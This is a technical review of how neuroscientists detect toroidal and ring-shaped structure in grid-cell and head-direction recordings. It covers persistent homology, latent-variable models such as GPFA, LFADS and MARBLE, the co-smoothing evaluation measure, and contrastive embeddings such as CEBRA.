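Covering a torus takes far more data than covering a ring, so earlier recordings of a few dozen cells were too small. Gardner and colleagues used Neuropixels probes, silicon needles with many closely spaced recording sites, to record 7,671 units in and around the entorhinal cortex of three rats, R, Q and S. They found six grid modules by grouping cells with similar spatial firing patterns. Each module had between 65 and 165 "pure" grid cells after they excluded those that also responded to head direction.

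They smoothed each cell's spikes with a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds (25 in slow-wave sleep) and took a population vector every 50 milliseconds. In waking sessions, they dropped moments when the rat moved slower than 2.5 centimetres per second. They kept the 15,000 vectors with the highest average activity (12.5 minutes of recording), z-scored each cell, and projected the vectors onto the first six principal components.

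There is a good reason for choosing six. An idealised grid cell's firing map is a sum of three waves across the floor, in directions 60 degrees apart:

rate(x) = c + cos(k₁·(x − s)) + cos(k₂·(x − s)) + cos(k₃·(x − s))

Here x is the rat's position, k₁ to k₃ set the direction and spacing of the waves, and s is the cell's own shift. Each wave splits into cos(k·s)cos(k·x) + sin(k·s)sin(k·x), so the rates of all the cells in a module are mixtures of the same six functions of position, two per wave. The torus therefore fits in six linear dimensions. It has only two intrinsic dimensions because k₃ = k₂ − k₁, so only two of the angles, k₁·x and k₂·x, are independent. In the recordings, components after the sixth carried much less information about position.

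The next step was to thin the 15,000 points to 1,200. For each point i and its neighbour j, at cosine distance d_ij, Gardner and colleagues calculated a weight

w(i→j) = exp(−d_ij/σ_i)

and adjusted σ_i until the point's weights to its 1,500 nearest neighbours added up to log₂ 1,500. The two directions were then combined by the rule w(i→j) + w(j→i) − w(i→j) × w(j→i), as in UMAP, so weights of 0.5 and 0.2 become 0.6. The program picked points one at a time, always taking the one with the strongest links to the points not yet picked.

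They recalculated the weights among the 1,200 remaining points, now with 800 neighbours each, and used the negative logarithm of each weight as a distance. A weight of 0.6 gives a distance of 0.51, and smaller weights give longer distances. They then used Ripser to compute the barcode from these distances, with coefficients modulo 47.

For comparison, Gardner and colleagues shifted each cell's activity in time by its own random amount, which breaks the coordination between cells, and repeated the whole analysis 1,000 times. They counted a bar as significant if it was longer than every bar of the same dimension in the shuffled data. They call this threshold a heuristic because the statistics of barcodes are not yet well established.

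### Results in six modules

| Module | Pure grid cells | Open field | Wagon-wheel track | REM sleep | Slow-wave sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 93–111 | Torus | Torus | Torus | Only in bursty cells |
| R2 | 149–152 | Torus | Torus | Torus | Torus |
| R3 | 145–165 | Torus | Torus | Torus | Torus |
| Q1 | 94 | Torus | Torus | Torus | Torus |
| Q2 | 65 | Torus | Torus | Torus | Torus |
| S1 | 72–73 | Torus | Torus | No torus | No torus |

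"Torus" in the table means the barcode had the Betti numbers of a torus. In the open field, a square box 1.5 metres wide, every module's four long bars were longer than any bar in the shuffled data (p < 0.001).

The wagon-wheel track was a raised circular path with two crossing arms. Individual cells fired in less regular patterns there, but the barcodes still indicated a torus. Di Sarra and colleagues point out that the track contains circles, which could add loops to the neural activity. But a plain map of the track would have four loops and no void, so the track's shape alone doesn't explain the result.

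Betti numbers alone are not enough to identify a torus, because a sphere with two rings attached has the same ones. Gardner and colleagues therefore computed an angle from each loop. The two angles varied along directions 60 degrees apart on the floor of the box, as expected for a hexagonal lattice, and the vast majority of cells fired at a single location on the torus.

*Doughnut or Mickey Mouse?* (Ivshina, Anikeeva and Zhou, 2025) uses the cup product to test directly for the sphere with rings. If α and β are the cocycles for the two loops, their product assigns each triangle with corners a, b and c the number α(ab) × β(bc). On a torus, the sum of these numbers over the surface is non-zero, because a loop around the tube crosses a loop around the central hole. On a sphere with two rings attached, both cocycles can be zero everywhere on the sphere, so the product vanishes.

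Ivshina and colleagues report that this test detected toroidal structure in grid-cell recordings. The test can miss a noisy torus, so a negative result would not rule one out. In simulations at the highest noise level, it never detected the torus from 150 selected points, but it detected it in 80% of trials with 250.

Gardner and colleagues also asked whether a cell's spikes follow position on the torus more closely than position in the room. To keep the comparison fair, they decoded torus position only from the other cells and took the torus coordinates from a different session. They also added noise to match the error in tracking the rat. Torus position predicted the spikes better in at least five of the six modules, in both environments. The usual comparison for head-direction cells doesn't leave out the cell being predicted when decoding the internal state, so this result is better evidence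 that the internal state can differ from the measured one.

### The failures in sleep

Module R1 had no torus in slow-wave sleep when the analysis included all 111 pure grid cells. Gardner and colleagues then sorted the cells by the timing of their spikes during waking and found three classes: bursty cells, which fire in rapid clusters; theta-modulated cells, which follow the brain's theta rhythm of about 8 cycles per second; and non-bursty cells. When they analyzed only R1's 69 bursty cells, the torus reappeared.

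Fewer cells gave a clearer result because the smaller set excluded the theta-modulated cells, whose activity also reflected head direction. The theta-modulated class contained 80% of the cells tuned to both position and head direction, but only 11% of the pure grid cells. In R1 and S1, which had the most theta-modulated cells, correlations among these cells followed head direction more closely than torus position. Testing three subsets raises the probability of finding a torus by chance, but the classes came from waking data, so the sleep barcodes could not have influenced the classification.

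The failure in module S1 is harder to explain. Gardner and colleagues suggest that S1 had too few cells, but Q2 had even fewer and showed a torus in both kinds of sleep. Grid spacing may also matter. It was about 59 centimetres in S1 and 99 in Q2, and di Sarra and colleagues found that modules with smaller spacing need more cells to give an equally clear torus.

### From a stable torus to an attractor

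In a continuous attractor network, the connections between cells keep the activity within a continuous range of stable patterns. Typical grid-cell models arrange the cells on a sheet whose opposite edges are joined, so the wiring forms a torus. Activity settles into a bump on this sheet, and as the animal moves, signals about its speed and direction push the bump along.

Any mechanism that gives grid cells hexagonal maps with the same spacing and orientation will produce a torus, so finding one in a waking rat doesn't establish that the cells form a continuous attractor network. In feedforward models, for example, each cell acquires its map from its inputs, perhaps from place cells, without needing a bump of activity.

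Gardner and colleagues base their argument on the stability of the torus. Grid cells kept nearly the same positions on it relative to one another across environments and in sleep. Between the box and the track, a cell's location on the torus moved by 31.5 degrees on average, compared with 135.8 degrees when they shuffled the cells' identities. The shifts between waking and sleep were also about 30 degrees. Different place cells fire together in different environments and in sleep, so a torus built from their input should have changed too.

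The sleep result is the most persuasive part, because the senses provide no information about current location during sleep. As with the head-direction ring, though, the attractor could lie elsewhere, and nobody tested whether the activity returns to the torus after a disturbance. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that feedforward mechanisms may operate alongside the network.

A manifold's geometry can also change while its topology stays the same. *Speed modulations in grid cell information geometry* reports a "possibly toroidal" manifold that expands as the animal runs faster.

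### Independent cells with a shared rhythm

Di Sarra and colleagues challenge the attractor interpretation. They first replaced the yes-or-no question of whether a torus is present with a "degree of toroidality":

Γ = 1 − (bottleneck distance between the rescaled barcode and an ideal one)

Loops and voids have separate scores. For loops, the ideal barcode keeps the two longest bars and shortens all the others to the length of the shortest. Dividing each barcode by the largest difference between any two of its bars removes the effect of scale. Suppose four loop bars all begin at zero and have lengths 10, 9, 2 and 1. In the ideal version, the third bar has length 1 instead of 2. The largest difference between bars is 9, so the rescaled distance between the actual and ideal barcodes is 1/9 and the score is 1 − 1/9, or about 0.89.

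With only pure grid cells in the open field, the second day's recording of R3 scored 0.45 for loops and 0.56 for voids, and S1 scored 0.60 and 0.34. All other scores were between 0.62 and 0.86. S1 passed the significance test in the open field, but its torus was already weak there, so its failure in sleep is less surprising.

The evidence for a rhythm begins with the jitter experiment. Randomly shifting spike times destroyed the torus but not the cells' hexagonal maps. The size of the shift needed to destroy the torus varied by module. Module R1 lost its torus at 103 milliseconds, while shifts of 125 milliseconds lowered module R3's loop score only from 0.79 to 0.73.

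Blurred position is unlikely to explain the loss in R1. At its average speed of 13 centimetres per second, the rat moves just over a centimetre in 103 milliseconds, and the grid spacing is 58 centimetres. The critical times, roughly 100 to 500 milliseconds across modules, are closer to the periods of the theta rhythm, about 125 milliseconds, and the slower eta rhythm, about 250 milliseconds. However, jitter removes all fast coordination between cells, including any that an attractor creates, so this experiment can't separate the effects of these rhythms from those of an attractor.

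Di Sarra and colleagues then simulated 75 unconnected grid cells. Each cell fired randomly at a rate set by a hexagonal map of the room. When the rates of all the cells also rose and fell together at 4 and 8 cycles per second, the barcodes closely resembled those from real cells. The torus remained when they displaced the firing fields by up to 10–15% of the grid spacing.

Without the rhythm, scores were lower and varied much more between runs. Even in the rare runs with two long loops and a void, the void usually appeared only as the loops ended, whereas in the real data the loops and void existed together.

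Part of the rhythm's effect arises because the standard analysis keeps only the most active time points. With a shared rhythm, these mostly fall at its peaks, where the signal is strong. Without one, they are mostly times when many cells happened to fire more than expected, so the selection favours noise. In the simulations without a rhythm, choosing time points at random instead made the torus clearer. A rhythm therefore isn't strictly necessary for a torus, though it helps a great deal under the standard analysis.

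These simulations show that grid cells can produce a torus in the open field without connections between them. They don't explain why real grid cells share a spacing and orientation, because the simulations give every cell the same lattice from the start. They also don't explain the torus in sleep, when no movement through a room drives the cells. Di Sarra and colleagues limit their conclusions to the open field.

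### Does the torus reveal the wiring?

An attractor can hold grid-cell activity on a torus without the connections among the cells forming a torus. In *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor*, Benas, Fernandez and Kropff (2024) trained a network in which 225 place-like cells send signals to 100 grid cells. As a virtual animal explores, the connection from an input cell to a grid cell strengthens when both are active, and the grid cells gradually develop hexagonal maps. The connections among the grid cells stay fixed. In different versions of the network, the researchers arranged these connections in a torus, a ring or an open chain, or left them out.

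The maps became aligned in all three connected versions, but not in the version without connections. The population activity had the Betti numbers of a torus in 76 of 100 runs with toroidal wiring and in 82 of 100 with ring wiring. Benas and colleagues also checked that the activity was locally two-dimensional, had no edge and was not twisted like a Klein bottle. A closed surface that meets those conditions and has the Betti numbers of a torus must be a torus.

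Transposing the table of firing rates made the wiring visible. Each neuron became a point whose coordinates were its firing rates at 625 places in the room, so neurons with similar maps lay close together. Ring wiring gave the Betti numbers of a ring in 86% of runs, and the open chain gave a single piece without holes in 97%. Toroidal wiring usually gave two loops, but only 27 of 100 runs also had the void of a torus, probably because 100 neurons are too few to enclose it reliably.

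The same test would be useful on recordings, but it could not prove that the wiring is toroidal. In another version of the model, 20 short, overlapping chains aligned the maps without arranging the cells' firing positions in any characteristic pattern. Benas and colleagues also found that Isomap, with identical settings, produced a doughnut from the activity in some runs and a tetrahedron in others, so such pictures are a poor guide to how networks differ.

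Recordings from young animals provide a stronger test, because the maps in this model develop only through exploration. In *Toroidal topology of grid-cell activity precedes spatial navigation during development*, Guardamagna, Hermansen and colleagues (2026) found rings in rat pups nine days after birth and tori at ten days, before the pups' eyes and ears had opened and before they could walk properly. These internal maps started to align with landmarks only at about 15 or 16 days, when the pups began to explore, and stable grid patterns followed by three weeks. According to a seminar abstract from the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, the pups were asleep during the recordings and several tori were present at once.

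Gardner and colleagues had suggested that feedforward mechanisms might dominate early in development, before connections between grid cells mature. The pup recordings make that less likely, at least for mechanisms that form a map as the animal moves through space. Spontaneous activity before birth or soon after could still help form the connections, but the findings favour a circuit that can produce a torus without experience of space.

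### A torus during one-dimensional running

In *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* (2024), Hermansen, Klindt and Dunn found a complete torus in the grid-cell activity of mice running on a wheel. The mice moved in only one dimension, so the activity of cells that encoded only position would have traced a curve.

They first showed why the cells need sorting before analysis. UMAP and CEBRA, applied to all 483 grid cells from rat R, gave three-dimensional maps with no recognisable shape. The cells came from three modules with different spacings, and some also responded to head direction. Each module's activity repeats after a different distance, so the combined activity doesn't repeat from one tile to the next and should not be expected to form a single torus. The failure therefore comes mainly from mixing populations, and doesn't show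 that either method would miss the torus in one module.

Hermansen and colleagues grouped cells whose activity was strongly correlated at short time lags, without using the animal's position. Persistent homology showed three long bars for loops in the activity of one group of 75 cells. One of the corresponding angles followed head direction, and the other two followed the axes of the grid. This matches the pattern expected for a 3-torus, though the researchers didn't compute higher-dimensional holes. UMAP and CEBRA couldn't display this shape clearly, because a 3-torus doesn't fit into three dimensions without overlapping itself.

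They then applied the method to calcium imaging (tracking activity through changes in fluorescence) from a mouse that ran on a wheel and explored an open box. A group of 211 cells formed a torus in both tasks, and the cells kept their relative positions on it. While the mouse ran on the wheel, the activity moved across the torus mostly in one direction. Such a path can eventually cover the whole surface, because a line that winds around both loops at an irrational ratio never returns to its starting point.

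The same approach worked on recordings from mice running along a 400-centimetre virtual track. One recording contained three toroidal groups, with 25, 49 and 65 cells, and the other 118 contained 17 more. In those 118, the researchers accepted a group only if its cells' firing matched a hexagonal torus, so the count doesn't show how often grid cells form one.

The torus stayed the same when the researchers changed the display, but its alignment with the track changed. The alignment quickly disappeared when they lowered the contrast and returned when they restored the contrast. When they halved the rate at which the track moved relative to the wheel, the path across the torus during each trial became longer in 14 of 15 groups. The mouse had to run further to cover the same virtual distance, so its own movement must have contributed to the signal. A model in which each cell responds only to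 a fixed location on the track would not predict the longer path.

### Turning the torus back into a path

A location on the torus doesn't determine the animal's position in the room, because the same population vector occurs in every tile of the grid. A sequence of locations contains more information, which Yao and Yoon (2025) use in *Topological decoding of grid cell activity via path lifting to covering spaces* to recover the animal's movements from a single module, without training a decoder on measured positions.

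Their method tracks complete turns. If one of the torus angles goes from 350 degrees to 10 degrees, the activity has either moved back by 340 degrees or moved forward by 20 and crossed an edge of the tile. The method takes the smaller movement and records the new angle as 370 degrees. Doing this for both angles unrolls the path from the torus onto a flat plane. The samples must be close enough in time that neither angle changes by more than half a turn between consecutive samples.

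Because the unrolled path has an unknown scale and its axes may not be perpendicular, Yao and Yoon stretched, sheared, rotated and shifted it to fit the true path as closely as possible before measuring the error. They first tested the method on activity simulated with a continuous attractor network. In a simulated environment with one hole, the average error for pieces of the path was 1.2%. They then applied the method to 44 grid cells from a mouse on a virtual track. Across 441 runs, a straight line accounted for a median of 98.8% of the variance in the reconstructed path, compared with 79.2% for short pieces of simulated two-dimensional movement.

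They then used 111 cells from Gardner and colleagues' module R1, recorded in the open field. The average error for 20-second pieces of the path was 9.5% of the size of the box. Fitting each piece separately reduces the error, but mismatched pieces fitted the same way had an average error of 23.7%, so the reconstruction contained information about the route.

The full 21-minute path came out badly distorted. Each wrong decision about an edge shifts the rest of the path by a whole tile, about 58 centimetres in this module, and these errors accumulate. An animal that relied on this signal would need to correct them. Yao and Yoon suggest it could use place cells, boundary cells and visual landmarks, or compare several grid modules with different spacings.

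## Latent-variable models that use time and spiking noise

Before computing a barcode, researchers try to remove noise by smoothing the spikes and discarding outliers. With a latent-variable model, they instead describe how hidden states could have produced the spikes, including the noise, and then look for the states that make the recorded spikes most probable.

An unordered point cloud omits the timing of its points. If an animal was facing north a tenth of a second ago, it is probably still facing roughly north, so neighbouring bins can help to locate a noisy one. The cloud also doesn't include an estimate of how reliable each count is. Suppose a cell fires an average of 0.5 spikes per bin when the animal faces north and 0.1 when it faces south. Under Poisson noise, an empty bin has a probability of e^(−0.5) = 0.61 for north and e^(−0.1) = 0.90 for south, so it is only slight evidence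 for south. A single spike has probabilities of 0.30 and 0.09, which favours north by more than three to one. Multiplying such ratios across cells and neighbouring bins can give a precise estimate of the heading even when each count alone is weak evidence.

A survey, *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (2026), gives the common form of these models as

x_t = f(x_{t−1}, u_t, ε_t)

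y_t ~ P(g(x_t, s_t))

The first line describes how the latent state x changes from one time bin to the next, given outside inputs u and random disturbances ε. In the second line, g converts the state into firing rates, with an optional correction s for recent history. P is the noise distribution that generates the spike counts y. Some models replace the first line with the weaker assumption that x varies smoothly.

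### Smooth paths through a flat space

Gaussian-process factor analysis (GPFA) makes that weaker assumption. Yu, Cunningham and colleagues introduced it in 2008, in *Gaussian-process factor analysis for low-dimensional single-trial analysis of neural population activity*, to replace the usual practice of smoothing the data and then running PCA. That practice smooths every neuron with the same kernel width, and PCA can't separate noise in individual neurons from changes in the population's state.

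GPFA treats the square-rooted counts as a linear function of a few latent variables:

y_t = C x_t + d + noise

Each neuron has its own noise variance. Each latent variable follows a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves that specifies how strongly the values at any two times are correlated. Here the correlation is almost exactly exp(−(t₁ − t₂)²/2τ²). If τ is 100 milliseconds, values 100 milliseconds apart have a correlation of 0.61, and values 300 milliseconds apart are nearly independent. Fitting the model estimates C, d, the noise variances and a separate τ for each latent variable, so the data determine how much to smooth.

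Yu and colleagues tested GPFA on 61 units from the premotor and motor cortex of a macaque reaching to 14 targets. They left out one neuron at a time and predicted its activity from the others on held-out trials. GPFA did as well as or better than the two-step methods at every kernel width and number of dimensions. Most values of τ were below 150 milliseconds, but one or two were usually around 300 and 500 milliseconds. The best number of dimensions was between 8 and 12, depending on the target.

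Those dimensions are linear because C is a linear map, so narrow tuning would inflate their number. GPFA can also make holes harder to detect. When there are few spikes, its estimate moves towards zero, which corresponds to the average population vector and, for a ring, lies inside the hole.

### Comparing a ring with a line

A Gaussian-process latent-variable model (GPLVM) replaces the linear map with a smooth tuning curve of unknown form for each neuron, and infers the curves and the latent states together. Standard versions place the states in flat space, which misrepresents angles such as heading. Headings of 1 and 359 degrees are neighbours, but on a line they fall at opposite ends, so any tuning curve that spans north is split in two.

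Jensen, Kao and colleagues (2020), in *Manifold GPLVMs for discovering non-Euclidean latent structure in neural data*, let the researcher choose the latent space. Neuron i's tuning curve comes from a Gaussian process in which the covariance between its values at two states g and g′ is

k(g, g′) = α² exp(−d(g, g′)/2ℓ²)

The distance d depends on the shape. On a ring it is 2(1 − cos Δ), where Δ is the angle between the states. This gives about 0.001 for headings of 1 and 359 degrees, and 4 for opposite headings. The length scale ℓ sets how quickly the tuning can change. The fit recovers the states only up to rotations, reflections and other changes that preserve distances.

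To compare shapes, Jensen and colleagues fit the model to half the time bins. In the other half, they infer the states from half the neurons and predict the activity of the rest. A model with the wrong shape should predict less accurately. They simulated ten datasets on each of three shapes: a torus, the set of all rotations in three dimensions, and a three-dimensional sphere. The correct shape had the highest held-out likelihood in all 30 datasets. They also fitted the model to simulated data on an ordinary sphere, but did not include that shape in the comparison.

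On real recordings, they compared only a ring with a line. The ring fit better for both the fruit fly's heading circuit and 29 neurons from the mouse thalamus, recorded in a session that the SPUD team had also analysed. For the mouse, the log-likelihood ratio was 127 ± 30 across ten splits of the data. This ratio depends on how much data the researcher holds out, so the ring's consistent advantage across splits is more informative than the ratio's exact value.

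This version treats the state in each time bin as independent of the others, so shuffling the bins would not change the fit. It also uses Gaussian noise, although Jensen and colleagues note that the model could be extended to include Poisson noise and temporal smoothness.

### LFADS and a learned rule for change

LFADS (latent factor analysis via dynamical systems) makes a stronger assumption about time than GPFA, that one fixed rule determines how each state leads to the next on every trial. In *Inferring single-trial neural population dynamics using sequential auto-encoders*, Pandarinath, O'Shea and colleagues (2018) learn this rule with a recurrent network.

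An encoder network first reads a trial's spike counts forwards and backwards and compresses them into an initial state g₀. A generator network then runs forward from g₀:

g_t = RNN(g_{t−1}, u_t)

f_t = W_fac g_t

r_t = exp(W_rate f_t)

The factors f are a few numbers that summarise the population's activity, and r holds each neuron's firing rate. The model treats the recorded spike counts as Poisson draws from those rates. If something unexpected happens during a trial, another network can infer an input u. This input has to be much simpler than the state, because unrestricted inputs could produce any sequence of states.

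Pandarinath and colleagues trained LFADS on 202 neurons from the motor and premotor cortex of a monkey that made about 2,300 reaches of 108 types. They gave the model no information about the movements. A linear decoder then estimated hand velocity from the firing rates LFADS inferred, with an average R² of 0.90, compared with 0.69 for GPFA, 0.66 for smoothed spikes and 0.34 for raw binned counts. Decoding with LFADS from only 25 neurons for horizontal velocity, or 50 for vertical, was more accurate than decoding with the other methods from all 202.

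This is excellent denoising, but decoding velocity is weak evidence about the shape of the manifold. The result also comes from a favourable case, because without inferred inputs, g₀ must account for all differences between trials except spiking noise. That is reasonable for an 800-millisecond reach, but not for a mouse foraging for half an hour, whose heading depends on turns that no initial state could predict.

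A network this flexible can also copy its input spikes to its output. *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* uses coordinated dropout to reduce this risk, hiding some of the input and training the network to predict the hidden part. It also trains many versions of the network in parallel and repeatedly replaces those that perform worst on held-out data with altered copies of the best. *Improved interpretability in LFADS models using a learned, context-dependent per-trial bias* describes another variant, which adds a learned offset for each trial.

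The noise model has to suit the recording too. For calcium imaging, *Improved inference of latent neural states from calcium imaging data* adds a model of how spikes produce fluorescence and fits LFADS to the raw signal. Even electrode recordings aren't quite Poisson, because cells fire in bursts and pause after each spike. *Identifying Latent Neural Dynamics with Recognition-Parametrised Gaussian Process Dynamical Systems* (2026) avoids an explicit model of spiking and learns only how the latent state moves. It recovered a known oscillator from 50 trials of simulated spikes and handled the effects of recent spikes better than SING, a related method that does model the spikes. Its latent variables are correct only up to a linear transformation. If that transformation is invertible, it preserves the number of loops but can change the lengths of their bars.

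### Local flow in MARBLE

Population activity that circles a ring clockwise can have the same barcode as activity that circles it anticlockwise. *MARBLE* (Gosztolai, Peach and colleagues, 2025) instead describes each state by the flow around it.

MARBLE starts from firing rates, so the researcher must handle spiking noise beforehand. The researcher also labels the trials by condition, assuming that trials with the same label follow the same dynamics. For each condition, MARBLE links neighbouring states in a graph and attaches an arrow to every state, usually the step x(t+1) − x(t) to the next state. The arrows within a few links of a state form its local flow field. A network then converts each flow field into a short latent vector, and training places the vectors of neighbouring states close together and those of other states far apart. An optional setting ignores the orientation of the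 flow, which helps compare animals whose recorded neurons differ.

Gosztolai and colleagues applied MARBLE to 44 sessions of recordings made with a 24-channel probe in a macaque reaching in seven directions. With three latent dimensions, it recovered both the order of states within each reach and the circular arrangement of the directions. LFADS preserved only the order within reaches, and CEBRA, trained with the reach directions as labels, preserved only the circular arrangement. MARBLE also decoded hand velocity better than either, though this required 20 dimensions.

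The comparison isn't entirely even because LFADS had no condition labels. MARBLE's training always treats states from different conditions as non-neighbours, which could help separate the seven reaches. But the labels don't specify which directions are adjacent, so the circular order must come from the activity. Gosztolai and colleagues acknowledge that LFADS may be better when unexpected inputs can occur.

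In hippocampal recordings from rats on a linear track, MARBLE's latent vectors gave more accurate estimates of position than those of CEBRA trained only on time (p < 0.0001). They were also more consistent between animals than the time-only CEBRA vectors, but less consistent than those CEBRA produced using the rats' position and direction.

A ring in MARBLE's output is not evidence of a hole in the point cloud. In one of the paper's toy examples, the states cover a flat patch with no hole, and the flow rotates around its centre. The latent vectors still form a ring because the flow points in every direction.

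### Good predictions from the wrong latents

Nobody knows the true latent states in a real recording, so researchers usually judge a model by co-smoothing. They infer the states from some of the neurons and use them to predict the others on test trials, much as Yu and colleagues did one neuron at a time. For each held-out neuron, the score is

(log-likelihood under the model − log-likelihood under the neuron's mean rate) / (number of spikes × log 2)

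in bits per spike. If a neuron fires 100 spikes and the model raises the log-likelihood by 20, the score is 20/69.3, or 0.29. The Neural Latents Benchmark, a public competition that began in 2021, made this a standard measure, and new methods such as *Computation-Aware Kalman Filtering with Model Selection for Neural Dynamics* (2026) still use it.

*When predict can also explain* (Dabholkar and Barak, 2024) shows that a high prediction score doesn't guarantee correct latents. Dabholkar and Barak simulated spikes from a hidden Markov model, which jumps between discrete states that each have fixed firing probabilities. This true model had four states in a cycle. They then trained 400 models with 4 to 15 states on the simulated spikes, and all of them scored well. The true states were easy to decode from any trained model's states. But decoding a trained model's states from the true ones was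 not always possible, because many models had extra states and transitions. One had an extra branch leading into the cycle, which didn't hurt its predictions because the branch's states had the same firing probabilities as the true ones.

To fix this, they propose few-shot co-smoothing, which freezes the model and fits a new readout to a separate set of neurons using only k trials. Duplicate states now lower the score because each gets a smaller share of the data. Suppose a neuron's firing probability is the same in two successive bins. A model with no extra dynamics estimates it from 2k observations, while one that uses a different state for each bin has only k for each estimate. The expected loss in log-likelihood is about 1/(2k) for the first model and 1/k for the second. With many trials both losses become negligible, so ordinary co-smoothing misses the difference.

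The same problem appears in recordings from a monkey's motor cortex. Two LFADS models scored 0.3647 and 0.3643, yet their latent trajectories differed. The true states are unknown, so Dabholkar and Barak tested how well each model's latents could be decoded from those of all the others, since features peculiar to one model should be hard to recover. This measure tracked few-shot scores but not ordinary scores. The evidence is limited. They used one dataset, chose k and another setting to separate the models, and could not have detected an unneeded feature that all the models shared.

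Extra latent dynamics can also change the topology. For example, if a model of head-direction cells has a latent state that includes both heading and an unneeded variable that tracks time, the state traces a helix as the animal turns. The helix has no loop, but the predicted firing rates still go around a ring. It is therefore safer to compute a barcode from the predicted rates than from the latents.

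A readout can also be too flexible. *Latent kinetic Ising models of neural spike trains* (2026) warns that an overly expressive model of spike generation may absorb temporal structure that belongs in the latent dynamics. The predictions might then still be good even though the latents are too simple.

### Held-out likelihood or a barcode

Testing for a ring by likelihood requires a list of candidate shapes, a noise model and tuning curves that vary smoothly over each shape. A barcode requires none of these, but it does require a suitable distance and a null model for judging the bars. Stray points also affect a barcode more than a likelihood, to which each point adds only one term.

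A likelihood test always ranks one candidate shape highest, even if the true shape isn't on the list. In the mouse thalamus, the ring's better fit rules out a line, but not a torus or a cone. A plane would have been a harder test, because a ring fits inside a plane without being cut. The fit can show that a candidate is too large. When Jensen and colleagues fitted a torus to simulated data from a ring, with a separate length scale for each angle, the neurons turned out to be tuned to only one of the two angles, and the torus fitted exactly as well as the ring. The fit doesn't show in this way that a candidate is too small, so a more flexible model should be included to see whether it predicts better.

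The choice of model can also unintentionally exclude a shape. Bouss and colleagues fitted visual cortex activity with a normalizing flow, an invertible network that gives exact likelihoods and turns a flat latent space into a curved manifold. Bending and stretching a flat sheet can't close it into a ring, so a ring could appear only as a dense band on the sheet.

A barcode can reveal an unexpected loop, but it can't distinguish between shapes without holes. A line, a sheet and the cone from non-REM sleep all give one infinite bar. Jensen and colleagues fitted the fly recording with a model whose latent space combines a ring and a line. The ring coordinate matched the heading angle from the simpler model, and the line coordinate rose with overall activity. A cone can be described by the same two coordinates, so fitting this model to the non-REM recordings would be a direct way to look for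 the heading code there.

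## Contrastive and label-guided embeddings

Latent-variable models can predict spikes equally well from quite different latent states. Experimenters can narrow the choice by using something else they measured, such as the animal's position on a track. But an embedding built using position may show the layout of the track regardless of the shape of the neural activity.

### Why a label helps

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns a population vector into a probability distribution over a few latent variables, and the decoder turns those variables back into firing rates. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises latent distributions that differ from a prior, usually an isotropic Gaussian.

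Rotating every point of that cloud about its centre, by an angle that grows with its distance from the centre, leaves the cloud as a whole looking exactly the same but turns a straight path through it into a spiral. A decoder that first undoes the rotation predicts the same spikes, so the latents aren't identifiable, meaning that no amount of data can show which version is right.

Zhou and Wei (2020), in *Learning identifiable and interpretable latent models of high-dimensional neural activity using pi-VAE*, address this by making the prior depend on a measured label u, such as position or reach direction:

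z ~ p(z | u)

y ~ Poisson(f(z))

Each label value now has its own Gaussian distribution of latents z, and f maps the latents to firing rates. The twist would bend the off-centre distributions into curved, non-Gaussian shapes, which the model doesn't allow.

The identifiability theorem requires that no two latent states produce the same firing rates, and that the label changes the distribution of the latents in enough independent ways. If the label sets a mean and a variance for each latent, a model with two latents needs at least five label values. When these conditions hold, two models that fit equally well must agree up to a linear transformation of the latents and their squares. Zhou and Wei acknowledge that these assumptions are hard to verify on real recordings.

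pi-VAE decoded the position of a rat running back and forth on a 160-centimetre track, using 25 milliseconds of activity from 120 hippocampal cells. Its median error was 12 centimetres, against 15 for ordinary place-field tuning curves. The latents formed two bands, one for each running direction. The most interesting result is that fluctuations around the bands had a rhythm of about 10 cycles per second, which matched the theta rhythm in the same rat's brain, even though the labels contained no such rhythm.

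### How CEBRA chooses its pairs

CEBRA, described in *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis* (Schneider, Lee and Mathis, 2023), uses contrastive learning to train an encoder, without a decoder or a model of spiking. For each reference moment, the program draws one "positive" moment that should land nearby in the embedding and many "negative" moments that should land further away. The researcher decides how to draw both kinds.

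In time-only training, the positive sample comes a fixed interval after the reference (250 milliseconds in the rat data), and the negative samples come from random points in the session.

Behavioural training instead uses labels to choose the positive example. The program collects all the changes in position that occurred over 250-millisecond intervals, picks one at random and adds it to the reference position. If the rat is at 60 centimetres running right and the change is 12 centimetres, the positive example is a moment when the rat was near 72 centimetres and running right, perhaps on a different lap. A hybrid version trains some outputs on both behaviour and time, and the rest on time alone.

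The encoder for the rat data is a small convolutional network that takes ten time bins at once as input. It divides each output vector by its length, which puts every point on a sphere of radius 1. With three outputs, this sphere is the surface of an ordinary ball.

### The InfoNCE loss

Training minimises the average of a loss called InfoNCE:

loss = −ψ(x, y₊) + log Σᵢ exp ψ(x, yᵢ)

ψ(x, y) = f(x)·f(y) / τ

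Here x is the reference activity, y₊ the positive, the yᵢ the negatives and f the encoder. Because the encoder's outputs have length 1, f(x)·f(y) is the cosine of the angle between the points f(x) and f(y) on the sphere. The temperature τ sets how strongly differences in angle count.

Suppose τ = 1, the positive has cosine 0.9, and four negatives have cosines 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −0.9. The exponentials for the negatives are 1.65, 1, 0.61 and 0.41, which sum to 3.66, so the loss is −0.9 + log 3.66 = 0.40. If the encoder put every moment at the same point, all the cosines would be 1 and the loss would be log 4 = 1.39. Schneider and colleagues therefore subtract the log of the number of negatives and use the result as a measure of fit. It is −0.99 in this example and 0 when all the points coincide.

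With unlimited data and a flexible enough encoder, the loss is lowest when

ψ(x, y) = log [p(y | x) / q(y | x)] + C(x)

where p and q are the probabilities of drawing y as a positive and as a negative, and C can depend only on the reference. The encoder thus learns how much more likely one moment is than another to be a partner of the reference. If the labels have nothing to do with the activity, the ratio is 1 everywhere and there is nothing to learn.

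### What the theorems guarantee

Two fully trained CEBRA models will agree up to a linear transformation if their datasets share the same distribution of latents and the embedded points vary in enough independent directions. These conditions are fairly weak. But as the supplement to *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis* points out, two models can agree without either having recovered the variables that drive the neurons.

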